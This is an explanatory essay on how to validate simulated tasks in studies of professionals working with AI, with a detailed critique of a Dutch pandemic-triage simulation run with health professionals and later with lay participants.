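# Validating Simulated Tasks for Studies of Professionals Working with AI

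## What a simulated task is and what it means to validate one

A simulated task environment is an artificial setting, from a screen game to a mock hospital room, that reproduces chosen features of real work for an experiment. Researchers who study how nurses, firefighters, soldiers or doctors work with artificial intelligence (AI) usually do so in such settings. Validation means finding out how far to trust the conclusions they draw there.

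A researcher may want to know whether a nurse will overrule a wrong recommendation from an AI system. One night, the system rates a patient as stable and advises leaving him alone until morning, but he is breathing faster than he was an hour ago. The nurse can follow the recommendation or call the doctor. The researcher cannot deliberately introduce the wrong recommendation on a real ward, because the patient might die. Waiting for the system to make a mistake doesn't help much either, because mistakes would be rare, each would involve a different patient and nurse, and some would go unnoticed. The hospital may not have such a system at all, since much of this research concerns AI that nobody has built yet.

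A simulated ward avoids these obstacles. The patient is a mannequin or a drawing, every nurse meets the same one, and the AI can be a script or a hidden colleague who types its messages (the Wizard of Oz method). Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, similarly note that simulation lets assessors of health professionals standardize conditions and present rare illnesses on demand without putting patients at risk. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, add savings in time and cost. They also report that simulations in this field range from two-dimensional grid worlds to virtual reality, and that most of those in a recent review had been used only once or twice. A research team can therefore seldom rely on evidence from earlier uses of the same task, and has to justify its own.

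Researchers recruit domain professionals, people with training and experience in the work that the task imitates, for their knowledge, habits and sense of professional duty, even though students would be cheaper to recruit. A nurse, for example, knows what faster breathing can mean, and a participant without that knowledge could not have a good reason to disagree with the AI. She also has established habits of judgment. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) note in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that experienced participants may recognise when a task leaves out information they would normally use, while novices have no developed way of judging for an experiment to capture. A nurse is also used to answering for patients and may carry some of that duty into the simulation, though how much is an open question. She can judge whether the simulated ward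 is realistic, but judging whether a questionnaire measures felt responsibility requires an expert in research methods.

### Human control, responsibility and reliance

Whether the nurse overrules the AI is relevant to three different things, and measuring one does not measure the others.

Human control is a person's ability to direct, correct or stop what the human-AI team does. A task can show it only if the person has real options to intervene. A simulated ward offers none if the nurse can only press "accept", and very little if she can override the AI but the patient follows a fixed script regardless. How she exercises control depends largely on the team design pattern, a reusable description of how a human and an AI divide tasks, authority and communication. Verhagen and colleagues mention patterns for morally sensitive work that leave moral decisions to the human and the rest to the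 machine. Under such a pattern, the system passes the moral decisions to the nurse. If she instead supervises a system that acts by itself, she first has to notice that a decision is needed. Meaningful human control demands more, because the AI system must respond to human moral reasons and its actions must be traceable to a responsible person. A working override button does not guarantee this, for instance if the nurse cannot tell why the system rated the patient as stable.

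Experimental control, unlike human control, is the researcher's ability to hold conditions equal so that a difference in behaviour can be traced to one cause. Increasing one kind of control can reduce the other. If the nurse can ring a colleague, wait ten minutes or examine the patient again, she has more human control, but the researcher has less experimental control because each nurse may now face a different course of events.

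Responsibility concerns who answers for the outcome. An experiment can't change how hospitals and courts formally assign it, but it can measure whether the nurse feels responsible. To feel responsible, she has to notice the consequences of her decision. If the patient disappears from the screen the moment she clicks, she has little to feel responsible for, and a low score on the questionnaire afterwards may reflect the task more than the AI.

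Reliance is acting on an AI's output. It is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, so a task that measures appropriate reliance must include some wrong advice. If an AI makes twenty correct recommendations and two nurses follow them all, their data look identical even if one checked every recommendation and the other checked none. If five of the twenty are wrong, a nurse who checks well follows fifteen, while one who doesn't check still follows all twenty. These counts don't measure whether a nurse feels responsible, because a nurse can rely on the AI appropriately and still think the manufacturer is responsible for whatever happens.

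### Fidelity and validity on the simulated ward

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real task. A simulation can match the task in appearance (physical fidelity), in how it responds to what people do (functional fidelity), or in the thinking and stress it evokes (psychological fidelity). On the simulated ward, physical fidelity comes from the bed, the monitor and the dim light. Functional fidelity means that the oxygen reading climbs when the nurse gives oxygen, and that somebody answers when she rings the doctor. Psychological fidelity is harder to see, because it depends on whether she weighs the same signs as she would at work, with the same interruptions, and whether she is at all worried. Physical fidelity is the easiest kind for a laboratory to buy. *Using clinical simulation to evaluate a video telehealth consultation summary application* describes one such laboratory,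 the Validitron, which has themed home and clinic rooms with observers behind one-way glass.

A simulated task can be valid in several senses. Face validity is the degree to which the simulation looks right to those who judge it, as when a nurse says it could be her own ward. Content validity is the degree to which it includes the parts of the real task that matter to the research question. In a study of nurses overruling an AI, these would include a chart with evidence against the AI's recommendation, other patients who need attention, and a doctor who may not welcome a call at three in the morning. Construct validity is the degree to which a task or measure captures the quality the researcher wants to study, such as skill or felt responsibility. If the researcher counts every call to the doctor as a rejection of the AI's advice, a nurse who always calls at midnight and never read the advice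 will wrongly appear to have used independent judgment. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings and systems, such as day staff, a children's ward or next year's AI.

One common check on construct validity is the known-groups comparison. Researchers give the same task to groups that should differ in the skill being measured, such as experienced nurses and students, and check whether their scores differ. A difference is encouraging, but it can come from something other than the skill the task is meant to measure. Experienced nurses might score higher merely because they know the monitor.

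A task can do well on some of these qualities and badly on others. A mock ward that nurses find realistic has high physical fidelity and face validity, but if its AI is always right, it can't show whether nurses reject wrong advice. A list of charts on a laptop looks nothing like a ward, but if nurses work against a clock and one recommendation in ten is wrong, they may reason much as they do at work. Harris, Bird and colleagues (2020) give a simpler example in *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments in Experimentation*. A researcher studying how people catch a ball in virtual reality needs the ball's motion and depth to be right, but doesn't need the ball to look realistic.

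Harris and colleagues wrote mainly about virtual reality for training skilled movement in fields such as sport and surgery. They thought people in these fields too often judged a simulation by its graphics. They paired each quality with a way to test it, and the last column below applies their tests to the nurse.

| Quality | How to test it | On the simulated ward |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Ask users whether the simulation is plausible | Nurses rate how like a ward it is |
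| Construct validity | See whether scores separate real experts from novices and track improvement | Experienced nurses spot the worsening patient sooner than students |
| Physical fidelity | Ask users about realism and measure their sense of "being there" | Nurses report whether they felt present on a ward |
| Psychological fidelity | Compare mental effort, gaze or brain activity between the real and the virtual task | Nurses look at the same signs as on shift |
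| Affective fidelity | Record emotion, by self-report or bodily signs, and compare it with the real task | Heart rate rises as it would on a bad night |
| Ergonomic fidelity | Track movements and compare them with the real action | Mostly beside the point for a decision to ring a doctor |

These labels differ slightly from the earlier ones. Harris and colleagues separate stress from thinking, put the behaviour of objects under physical fidelity, and have no entry for content validity. They order their list by importance, not by the sequence in which to check each item. They propose that construct validity and psychological, affective and ergonomic fidelity directly affect whether training carries over to the real task, while physical fidelity and face validity matter only indirectly, by making people willing to use the simulation. They offer this proposal for others to test, and it concerns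 how well a simulation trains people. The nurse is not there to be trained. The study needs her to treat the AI as she would at work, so face validity could matter directly, because she might treat the AI differently in a simulated ward she finds ridiculous.

A larger problem is that several of these tests compare the simulation with the real task, which isn't always possible. Harris and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons made shorter and more frequent glances during real operations than in the virtual version, which the researchers attributed to distraction and stress. Nobody can run that comparison for a nurse who receives deliberately wrong AI advice about a real patient. Researchers have to rely instead on professionals' opinions, comparisons between groups, or related real work that leaves records.

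### Validating a conclusion

The chapter *Validity* in the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014 edition) calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Test developers validate an interpretation of scores for a stated use, and each further use needs its own support. The same principle applies to experiments. Researchers validate a conclusion drawn from a simulation for a stated purpose, so a few favourable checks do not make the simulation itself valid.

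Cook and Hatala illustrate the point with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Physicians no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. The same test remains useful for monitoring men after treatment for prostate cancer. In keeping with the view that validity depends on how a test is used, the *Standards* describe types of evidence instead of types of validity, and "content validity" is best read as a name for one type of evidence. Cook and Hatala would drop "face validity" entirely, because it refers either to surface appearance, which proves little, or to features that matter, which belong under content. Simulation researchers still use the term, and it does describe what many of them collect.

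To find the weak point in a conclusion, Cook and Hatala describe a scheme by the measurement theorist Kane, who breaks the path from performance to decision into four inferences. For the nurse they would run like this:

- Scoring: the recorded override really was a rejection of the AI's advice.
- Generalisation: her choices over, say, eight simulated patients reflect how she would treat other patients in the same simulation.
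- Extrapolation: how she acts in the simulation reflects how she acts on the ward.
- Implications: the result justifies a decision, for example to let the AI set how often nurses check on patients.

Researchers can also use the scheme outside examinations. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* applies it to a simulation for medical students that was built to study how people reason together about a diagnosis. In studies of planted AI errors, extrapolation is usually the inference with the least evidence.

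Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, were able to test extrapolation because their subject leaves records. They built an online emergency department in which physicians at hospitals without a trauma centre decide which injured patients to transfer to one. No AI takes part. Of the 45 physicians who used it, 38 also had accessible records of real patients from the previous three years, so the researchers could compare each physician with himself or herself. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from which way they lean when unsure. With H as the share of severe cases that a physician transfers and F as the share of minor cases, the first quantity is

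d′ = ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(F / (1 − F)).

In the simulation, the physicians transferred 84% of severe cases and 37% of minor ones. Putting those pooled rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 2.2. The leaning, or decisional threshold, is ln((1 − F) / F), which depends only on the minor cases. The same formulas could measure reliance if H were the share of wrong recommendations that a nurse rejects and F the share of correct recommendations that she rejects. A high d′ would then mean that she can tell bad advice from good, and the threshold would measure her general reluctance to overrule recommendations.

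Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, Mohan and colleagues found that the ability to tell cases apart in the simulation correlated moderately with the same ability in practice (0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.76). They found no such relation among physicians who saw fewer, and no clear relation between the threshold for transfer in the simulation and in practice (0.22, interval −0.12 to 0.51). The simulation therefore offers some support for conclusions about the diagnostic skill of physicians who see more of these patients, but none yet for conclusions about anyone's willingness to transfer. The threshold result is only weak evidence that behavior in the simulation differs from behavior in practice. The researchers had planned for 64 participants, and the interval still includes moderate correlations.

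The same physicians reported strong content validity, but the researchers assessed this partly by asking how realistic the experience was, which is closer to face validity. The better evidence of content validity is that the team built the cases from clinical data and revised them with a panel of trauma surgeons and emergency physicians. The physicians' favourable opinion applied to the whole simulation and did not indicate that one measure would track practice better than the other.

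### Sampling situations as well as people

Half the injured patients in that simulation had severe injuries. In the physicians' own departments, such patients are so rare that ten a year counts as high volume. How readily a doctor transfers patients plausibly depends on how often transfer proves necessary, so the higher share of severe injuries might by itself have shifted the physicians' threshold for transfer. That is a guess about this simulation, but the general concern that an unrealistic mix of cases can change people's decisions is old.

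The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued from the 1940s on that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called representative design. His former student Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, calls the usual practice a "double standard". Psychologists would recruit up to several hundred people to judge someone's character, show them all the same one or two people, and then report on how well people judge others in general. A study that gives two hundred nurses one simulated patient and one wrong recommendation has the same flaw. It may support a conclusion about nurses, but only for that patient and that mistake. Hogarth, who recommends Brunswik's standard to economists, blames notable failures of psychological experiments on unrepresentative situations.

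Brunswik tried his method in a study of size perception. An experimenter followed a student for four weeks and stopped her at random moments, 180 times, to have her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Dhami and colleagues, who recount this, add that Brunswik preferred to sample situations at random from a defined set, the "reference class". For the nurse, the reference class might be all the occasions in a year when a monitoring system rates a deteriorating patient as stable.

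Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity", which he used narrowly to mean the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, such as grey hair and age. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) cites his complaint about experiments in which rats always found food behind the black door and never behind the white one. The door's colour was a perfect cue, and cues outside the laboratory are hardly ever perfect. An AI's advice is also a cue in this sense. If half the patients are deteriorating and the AI is right about a share p of each group, the correlation between its advice and the truth is 2p − 1. The correlation is therefore 0.8 for an AI that is right nine times in ten. A researcher who makes the AI wrong half the time, to collect plenty of overrides, reduces the correlation to zero. Nurses who notice will reasonably stop listening to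 the AI, and researchers can then learn little from their behaviour about how they would treat the better system.

Most researchers now use the term differently, to mean how well a simulated situation represents the real working situation. Hammond regards this use as a corruption that confuses the term with representative design. In a second paper of the same year, *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman and his co-authors collect several competing definitions and find that researchers seldom explain which one they mean. They advise naming the specific context instead of appealing to the "real world". The modern sense does little harm where researchers follow that advice, because somebody could check a claim such as "ecologically valid for night shifts on a surgical ward with one nurse to eight patients". Ecological validity in this sense is also distinct from external validity,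 since a faithful copy of one ward can still produce a finding that doesn't hold on another.

Brunswik's programme is hard to carry out. Critics asked how anyone could sample situations, and he conceded that his study of size lacked a precisely defined reference class. Dhami and colleagues describe a compromise by Hammond, in which the researcher constructs cases that match real ones in how many cues there are, how they vary and how they correlate. One team used it to study how 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways, each described by ten cues, and checked their judgements against accident rates over seven years. Hammond expected recordings and simulations to make Brunswik's programme easier to carry out. There is no equivalent of the accident rates for an AI that does not exist yet, so researchers have to decide for themselves how often it errs and in what way.

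These arguments reflect a conflict between realism and experimental control. In what Dhami and colleagues call systematic design, the researcher varies one or a few factors and holds the others constant or lets them vary at random, which gives the best evidence of cause. Brunswik objected that this separates factors that naturally occur together and can produce combinations that never occur. A researcher who replays fifty real nights to the nurse keeps the natural combinations, but cannot easily tell whether she overruled the AI because of the patient, the workload or the wording of the advice. Changing only the advice would isolate its effect, but on a night that may never happen on any ward. Hammond reports that many experimenters accept this limitation because they want to test a hypothesis and have no wish to generalise beyond the laboratory. He thought the argument with them had reached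 an impasse. Brunswik lamented that hybrids of systematic and representative design would prove more popular than representative design itself, but his own experiments moved towards such hybrids.

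## Hospital triage judged by health professionals

Representative design needs real situations to sample from, and sometimes there are none. In November 2020, Dutch hospitals were preparing for a national shortage of intensive care beds that had not happened yet. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that month in which seven health professionals worked through a simulation of such a shortage, first alone and then with an AI agent. The task was medical triage, deciding which patients get which care. The researchers, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, wanted to know whether people feel in control of an AI partner when its decisions have moral weight.

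The researchers divide meaningful human control into three measurable things: whether people experience control, whether the team follows ethical guidelines, and whether it follows the human's own moral values. The experiment mainly explored the first. Participants' reports of control are of little use if they find the task absurd, so the researchers also asked them how realistic it was. The average ratings, about 76 out of 100, are the main evidence for the task's validity.

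### The simulated emergency unit

The participant plays the doctor in an emergency unit on a computer screen. Patients waiting for a decision appear on the left, and a floor plan on the right shows a waiting room, an intensive care unit, a general ward and an exit. A bar at the top shows the numbers of occupied beds, recoveries and deaths. The participant can look up each patient's age, profession, marital status, general fitness and severity of symptoms before sending the patient to intensive care (maximum care), the ward (moderate care) or home (no care).

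The simulation has too few beds, so someone eventually has to decide who gets the last one. The researchers arranged the order of arrivals to produce such dilemmas and tested it in several pilots. Slow decisions also harm patients, whose condition worsens while they wait without care. Health rises or falls by a fairly simple linear function of symptoms, fitness and care, and faster than it would in a hospital. The researchers gave participants written medical and ethical guidelines based on Dutch ones. Participants were to follow their own moral values where they found the guidelines unclear or inappropriate.

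The task has little physical fidelity because it represents the hospital as a floor plan. Its functional fidelity is better because a patient sent home can die as a result, and the participant sees the number of deaths go up.

### Three ways to work with the agent

The researchers chose three team design patterns, drawing on *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same people.

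Under the advice pattern, the agent recommends care for each patient and shows the estimated chance of survival for every option, and the human makes all the decisions. Under the divided-patients pattern, the agent proposes which patients it will handle and which it will leave to the human, who can change the division at any time. This is meant to give the human the morally difficult cases and more time to think about them. Under the autonomous pattern, the agent decides about every patient while the human watches. The human can ask for explanations but cannot intervene. Instead, the human fills in a questionnaire about moral values beforehand, which sets the agent's rules, and can in principle revise the answers afterwards.

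The researchers planned three kinds of explanation from the agent: its level of confidence, the patient details that influenced its decision, and the reasons for choosing one option over another.

All the agents were simple rule-based programs, because the researchers wanted to keep complexity and chance out of the experiment. To build the advice agent, they asked ten people without medical expertise to assign care to each of 16 patients, with no limit on beds. The agent recommended whatever most of the ten had chosen, or the next most popular option if no bed was free. The agents in the other two patterns used a score:

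score = base score + elicited score.

The base score is 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The elicited score comes from four questions that the participant answers before the divided-patients round, about whether to give priority by age (above or below 60), profession (medical or not), gender, and having children. For each priority the participant states, a patient who fits it gains 0.25 and one who doesn't loses 0.25. An answer of "no priority" changes nothing. A total of at least 2.5 means intensive care, from 1.5 up to 2.5 means the ward, and anything lower means home.

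Suppose a participant gives priority to people under 60, medical staff and parents, and has no preference about gender. A 45-year-old nurse with two children and average symptoms scores 2 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.75 and goes to intensive care. A 70-year-old retired bookkeeper with no children and severe symptoms scores 3 − 3 × 0.25 = 2.25 and goes to the ward. Under the rule as printed, the sicker patient gets less care even if intensive care is half empty.

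The agent would not bring this case to the human's attention either. Under the divided-patients pattern, it hands a decision to the human when two patients have the same score and only one bed is left. The nurse and the bookkeeper have different scores, so the agent would treat the choice between them as routine, although it is plainly a moral one.

*Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) describes the Dutch guidelines as a sequence of seven steps, each of which applies only if the earlier ones leave more patients than beds. The early steps are medical and include frailty and the chance of survival. Priority then goes to health workers who caught COVID-19 while protective equipment was scarce, and then to younger age groups. If that doesn't settle the matter, the triage team draws lots. None of the steps it describes refers to gender or children.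 The simulated agent instead adds all these personal characteristics to the symptoms from the start, and it ignores the patient's fitness. A participant could make the agent go by symptoms alone by answering "no priority" four times.

The questionnaire is how the human is supposed to control the agent in this study, so a crude triage rule matters here even though it might be harmless in a general study of how people supervise machines. If participants don't feel that the questionnaire gives them control, they may be reacting to its four blunt questions rather than to the idea of instructing an agent in advance.

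### Two questions after the solo round

Each session took about two hours, with one participant and one interviewer. The participant read the scenario and the guidelines and then triaged 16 patients alone. The interviewer then asked for two ratings from 0 to 100: how well the researchers' interpretation of medical triage matched the participant's own, and how well the stressors, such as time pressure and scarce beds, matched what the participant would expect in reality. They ended with a short, open conversation about the ratings.

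Participants then triaged 16 new patients with the advice agent, and afterwards did the divided-patients round and the autonomous round. They thought aloud as they worked. After each round they filled in questionnaires about control and the agent's explanations, and the interviewer based further questions on their answers. At the end, they said which pattern, if any, they would want in their own work.

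The task received an average rating of 75.71 (standard deviation 10.50), and the stressors received 76.43 (standard deviation 6.39). Two participants said that patients arrived too quickly. Van der Waa and colleagues took the ratings as reassurance that the task was suitable for studying meaningful human control.

The researchers do not report confidence intervals for the mean realism ratings. For seven people, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.45 × SD/√7, which gives about 66 to 85 for the task and 71 to 82 for the stressors. These intervals may be slightly too narrow. On a later question, four participants answered 5 and three answered 4, and the reported standard deviation of 0.49 is correct only if the researchers divided by seven instead of six. If they calculated the standard deviations of the realism ratings the same way, the intervals become about 65 to 86 for the task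 and 70 to 83 for the stressors.

If these seven people were a random sample from a profession, its average member would probably rate the task at 65 or more. But the researchers found them through personal and professional networks. Each person also gave the ratings face to face to a member of the team whose work they were judging, which may have made the ratings more generous. The intervals don't account for either problem.

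Seven people are more useful for finding faults than for estimating averages. If a share p of professionals would notice and mention a particular fault, the chance that at least one of seven mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)⁷. That chance is 92% if three in ten professionals would mention the fault, but only 52% if one in ten would. The complaint about pace is therefore worth taking seriously, but the sample is too small to show how common it would be, because two out of seven is compatible with anything from about 4% to 71% of such professionals.

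It is also unclear which profession the health professionals represent. In their introduction, the researchers call them qualified and experienced ambulance nurses. In the methods section, they describe four people who had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three who worked in a hospital. Neither description mentions an intensive care doctor. In the triage teams that Abma and colleagues observed, 25 of the 30 people were physicians, including nine intensive care specialists, who often had the most decisive role. In another field, *Feasibility, usability, and validity assessment of a novel plug-and-play virtual endoscopy simulator* recommends relying mainly on physicians with established experience of the procedure to judge a simulator's content. Ambulance nurses and Red Cross volunteers know a good deal about sorting patients under pressure, but that is a different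 job from deciding who gets the last intensive care bed.

Even a specialist could not have compared the simulation with real experience. When the Dutch minister for medical care sent parliament version 2.0 of the non-medical triage guideline on 24 November 2020, she described it as preparation in case a national shortage unexpectedly arose (*Brief van de Minister voor Medische Zorg*, 2020). The question about stressors therefore asked participants what they would expect, and their answers measure how far two groups of people agreed when imagining the same event.

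The researchers also did not say beforehand what rating would have been too low. This is normal practice. *Validation of a high-fidelity simulator for diagnostic knee arthroscopy training*, for example, also reports realism ratings without a statistical test, on the grounds that they are subjective expert judgments. But a rating of 76 is hard to interpret without a pass mark or a second simulation for comparison. If the same seven people had given 70 to a deliberately crude version, the 76 would be only weak evidence that the simulation was realistic.

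### From solo triage to working with an agent

The most serious gap is that participants rated the task before any agent had appeared. They had seen the patients, the beds and the guidelines, but not the agents' advice, explanations, proposed division of patients, or decisions made faster than participants could follow. Their ratings offer some support for the claim that the solo task resembles triage. The researchers also needed to show that working with these agents resembles working with an AI system in a hospital, and they collected no ratings on that. They could have done so by repeating the two questions after each round, which would have taken a few extra minutes.

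A pace that was tolerable in the solo round kept participants from using the agent's explanations, which the researchers wanted to assess. On average, participants found the stressors fairly realistic when they had only patients to attend to. Once the agent was added, they also had explanations to read and no time to read them. With the advice agent, participants said that the conditions kept them from forming a proper judgment of the explanations, and one complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Under the autonomous pattern, another said that reading one explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients.

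Afterwards, the participants rated the usefulness of the advice agent's explanations at an average of 3.38 on a five-point scale, slightly above neutral. This rating is hard to interpret because they had just said that they couldn't judge, and it probably reflects how useful they thought such explanations would be with more time. A more informative detail is that five participants in the divided-patients round wished they still had the survival statistics from the advice round, which they had regarded as a kind of explanation. They apparently had time for a few numbers but not for paragraphs, and some suggested visual explanations instead.

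The fast pace may have been a strength of the simulation, because doctors in a real crisis may also have no time for explanations. It would be useful to learn that before anyone spends years writing better ones. Van der Waa and colleagues lean towards this reading and recommend that agents adapt their explanations to the human's workload. This reading depends on the pace being about right. The triage teams observed by Abma and colleagues discussed eight written cases as a group and took 56 minutes on average, or about seven minutes per case. In the 2021 study, four rounds of 16 patients had to fit into about two hours along with the instructions and interviews, which leaves less than two minutes per patient. The slower sessions were also simulations, and no patient was getting worse in the meantime, so they don't establish the true pace, but they do suggest that the faster pace needs a justification.

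The accelerated deterioration may also have affected how much participants relied on the agent. In the divided-patients round, one participant deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner. That was sensible because patients in the simulation got worse quickly while they waited. But the researchers set the rate of decline, and the same participant might have checked the agent's work if it had been slower.

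In the advice round, many participants treated the agent's disagreement as a sign that they should change their decision. They assumed that its advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact it represented ten people without medical expertise who had not had to worry about the number of beds. The researchers suspect that participants trusted the agent too much, and they are probably right that something went wrong. But they could not measure whether reliance was appropriate, because they did not plant advice known to be wrong and did not report how often participants followed good and bad recommendations. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis, provides behavioural evidence from an experiment that paired participants with a biased or an unbiased advice agent in pandemic triage. Participants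 did not correct for the bias.

Van der Waa and colleagues describe their study as a first, qualitative one, meant to explore how professionals experience the three patterns and to improve the patterns, the task and the measures. They say the questionnaires were prompts for the interviews, not standalone measures, and warn that results from a single task are difficult to generalise. The sessions served these aims well, since they revealed that people don't read long explanations under pressure and mistake the source of advice. But the researchers go further in their conclusion and call the simulation valid. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of the same researchers, later ran an experiment with a pandemic triage simulation and expressly made no such claim about how real triage would go.

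### Felt responsibility

After each round, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they had felt responsible for the patients' well-being. The average was 4.58 with the advice agent and 4.16 with divided patients, which the researchers fairly describe as slightly less responsibility. With the advice agent, four people answered 5 and three answered 4, for a total of 32 points. The average with divided patients fits six people with a total of 25. Without the missing participant, the advice round total would be 27 or 28, so the drop is only two or three points across six people.

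That calculation assumes that six people completed the divided-patients round, which matches the methods section, where one participant missed the round for technical reasons. Yet in the results, five participants report a high workload under that pattern and "the other two" do not, which makes seven. The researchers are also inconsistent about which pattern people liked best. They report in different places that three of the seven preferred the advice pattern, that five ranked it first, and that all of them preferred it. Some of this may come from different interview questions, but "all" is hard to reconcile with the one participant who favoured the autonomous pattern on condition that the human could overrule the agent.

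The reaction to the autonomous agent was much clearer. All the participants found working with it uncomfortable, and six ranked it last. One said they didn't feel part of a team without a role in the decisions. The researchers report no average for felt responsibility in this round, but conclude from the interviews that it was lower than in the other two.

Every participant worked with the patterns in the same order, from the least autonomous agent to the most. By the autonomous round they had already triaged up to 48 patients, and may have been tired or less affected by the deaths of simulated patients. The fixed order suits interviews because it introduces people to the agent gradually, but it makes it impossible to attribute the small difference in felt responsibility to the pattern. The discomfort is easier to attribute to the pattern, because participants explained it mainly by the pace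 and their inability to overrule the agent, and the second reason is unrelated to the order.

People who cannot intervene unsurprisingly feel that they lack control. The researchers had hoped that the values questionnaire would make up for this, but no participant felt that it did, even though some noticed that the agent was following their answers. Van der Waa and colleagues infer that people feel in control when their input has immediate effects and lose that feeling when the effects come later. That may be so, but participants judged delayed control after using it only once. The autonomous pattern is meant to let people watch the agent, revise their answers and see the agent change, but the procedure ended before they could make any revisions.

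High ratings for experienced control may also overstate how much control participants had, at least by a definition the researchers cite. A NATO research group holds that meaningful human control requires informed choices in sufficient time. With the advice agent, most participants said they had adequate control, but they had no time to read the reasons for the agent's advice, and some changed their decisions to agree with it.

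### Asking whether a simulation looks right

The two realism questions mostly measured face validity. The one about the researchers' interpretation of triage comes close to content validity, but a single number cannot show which parts of triage were missing. Measurement specialists have a low opinion of face validity as evidence. Cook and Hatala compare relying on it to judging a car's speed by its colour. Harris and colleagues point out that a training simulation can have face validity and be useless, or lack it and be excellent. *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair*, a systematic review, contains a similar warning that a simulator may accurately copy the anatomy and steps of an operation even though nobody has shown that its scores are reliable.

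The objection in each case is that a simulation can look realistic without making people behave as they would in reality. A nurse might find the simulated shortage entirely convincing and still send the bookkeeper in the scenario home more readily than she would a real patient in front of her. She might also be unaware of this, and then no question about realism would reveal it.

Surgical educators have partly defended the practice. In *The Validation of Surgical Simulators*, Hughes, Fennelly and colleagues (2022) argue that ratings of realism are evidence of whether the intended users will accept a simulator, provided that researchers ask the right people. They also worry that nobody will collect any evidence if modern validity theory is too complicated to apply. They cite a 2010 review in which all 47 studies validating simulators for keyhole surgery used the older "types of validity" rather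 than modern validity theory. Of these studies, 38% examined face validity and only 11% examined content validity.

Acceptance matters even more for the triage study than for surgical training, because a study of moral responsibility depends on participants worrying a little about the simulated patients. They reported feeling stress and a duty to give every patient the best possible care, which is some evidence that the task engaged them.

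Users can also expose errors, especially when researchers ask about specific features. The knee simulator received an average of 9.02 for the clarity of the joint but 6.76 for how realistic it felt to manipulate, so its makers knew what to work on. The triage study used two overall ratings, which fell about 24 points short of 100, and only the complaint about pace helped explain why. Asking for separate ratings of the patient information, the guidelines, the rate of deterioration and each agent would have taken little effort and given the researchers more information.

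Cook and Hatala list think-aloud records as a way to check whether people reason as a task's designers intended. Van der Waa and colleagues had such recordings and used them to study the collaboration. They could also have used them to get better evidence of whether participants weighed frailty, survival and scarcity as the guidelines require, or had simply learned to finish in time.

A known-groups comparison would be harder. In *Assessing validity evidence for a serious game dedicated to patient clinical deterioration*, researchers in France gave a screen-based nursing game to students, recent graduates and intensive care nurses with more than four years' experience. They could expect the experienced nurses to do best. The triage researchers have no similar reason to expect one group to be better at choosing between a young mother and an old man. They could compare how closely groups follow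 the guidelines, but even that is an uncertain standard. Some of the hospital teams in the study by Abma and colleagues added their own considerations, partly to avoid choosing patients by age.

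## The same triage simulation with lay participants

In February 2021, three months after the sessions with health professionals, Van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO ran a revised version of the triage simulation with 21 people from outside medicine. They mainly wanted to find out whether they could measure meaningful human control, and secondarily how different ways of working with an AI agent affect it. They cited the professionals' view that triage was a plausible and suitable task, but did not claim that the simulation validly represented real pandemic triage.

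Unlike the professionals, the lay participants judged how believable the task was after working with each agent. They found it least believable with the autonomous agent, which complicates most comparisons between the agents.

### Why lay people, and why that winter

The participants were 19 to 47 years old, with an average age of 27. They had to have a higher education, good written English and an affinity with technology. The researchers excluded anyone who worked in medicine or studied it, because they wanted a homogeneous sample. In a group of 21, two or three nurses could noticeably shift an average. The researchers also told participants that the study was about how people experience difficult decisions, not how well they make medical ones.

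Studies can also even out what participants know by inventing the medical content. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a series of three experiments on biased AI recommendations, invented its clinical context, tissue images and AI system, partly to limit the influence of prior knowledge and beliefs.

Van den Bosch's team wanted participants who already had some beliefs. Dutch newspapers were writing about "code black", the point at which hospitals could no longer give every new patient normal care, and people were arguing about the government's protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds. The researchers assumed that this argument would help participants become morally involved in the task. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group from a calmer period, and nobody can now repeat the study under the same conditions. Participants also had to say whether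 a patient's age should count while the country was disputing that question.

### Four rounds with revised agents

Participants again played a doctor, with three intensive care beds, six ward beds and unlimited home treatment. Everyone triaged 16 patients alone and then 16 more under each of the three team design patterns: the agent advises, the participant and agent divide the patients, or the agent decides everything.

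This time the three patterns came in random order. The solo round still came first for everyone, so a difference between working alone and working with an agent could be due to practice. Each round also had its own series of patients, the same for all participants. The researchers made the four series similar, but if one was harder than the others, random order could not correct for it.

The agents for divided patients and autonomous triage used a new formula. Symptoms still count for 1 to 3 points, and five priorities, each between −1 and 1, adjust the total:

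score = symptoms + (fitness + age + profession + gender + marital status) / 5.

A score of 3 or more means intensive care, a score from 2 up to 3 means the ward, and a lower score means home. Participants' stated values determine the priorities for gender and marital status. For age and profession, the agent uses the ethical guidelines unless the participant has stated a preference. Under the divided-patients pattern, the agent hands patients to the human if their scores are within half a point of each other, or if it would have to give a patient less care than their score indicates.

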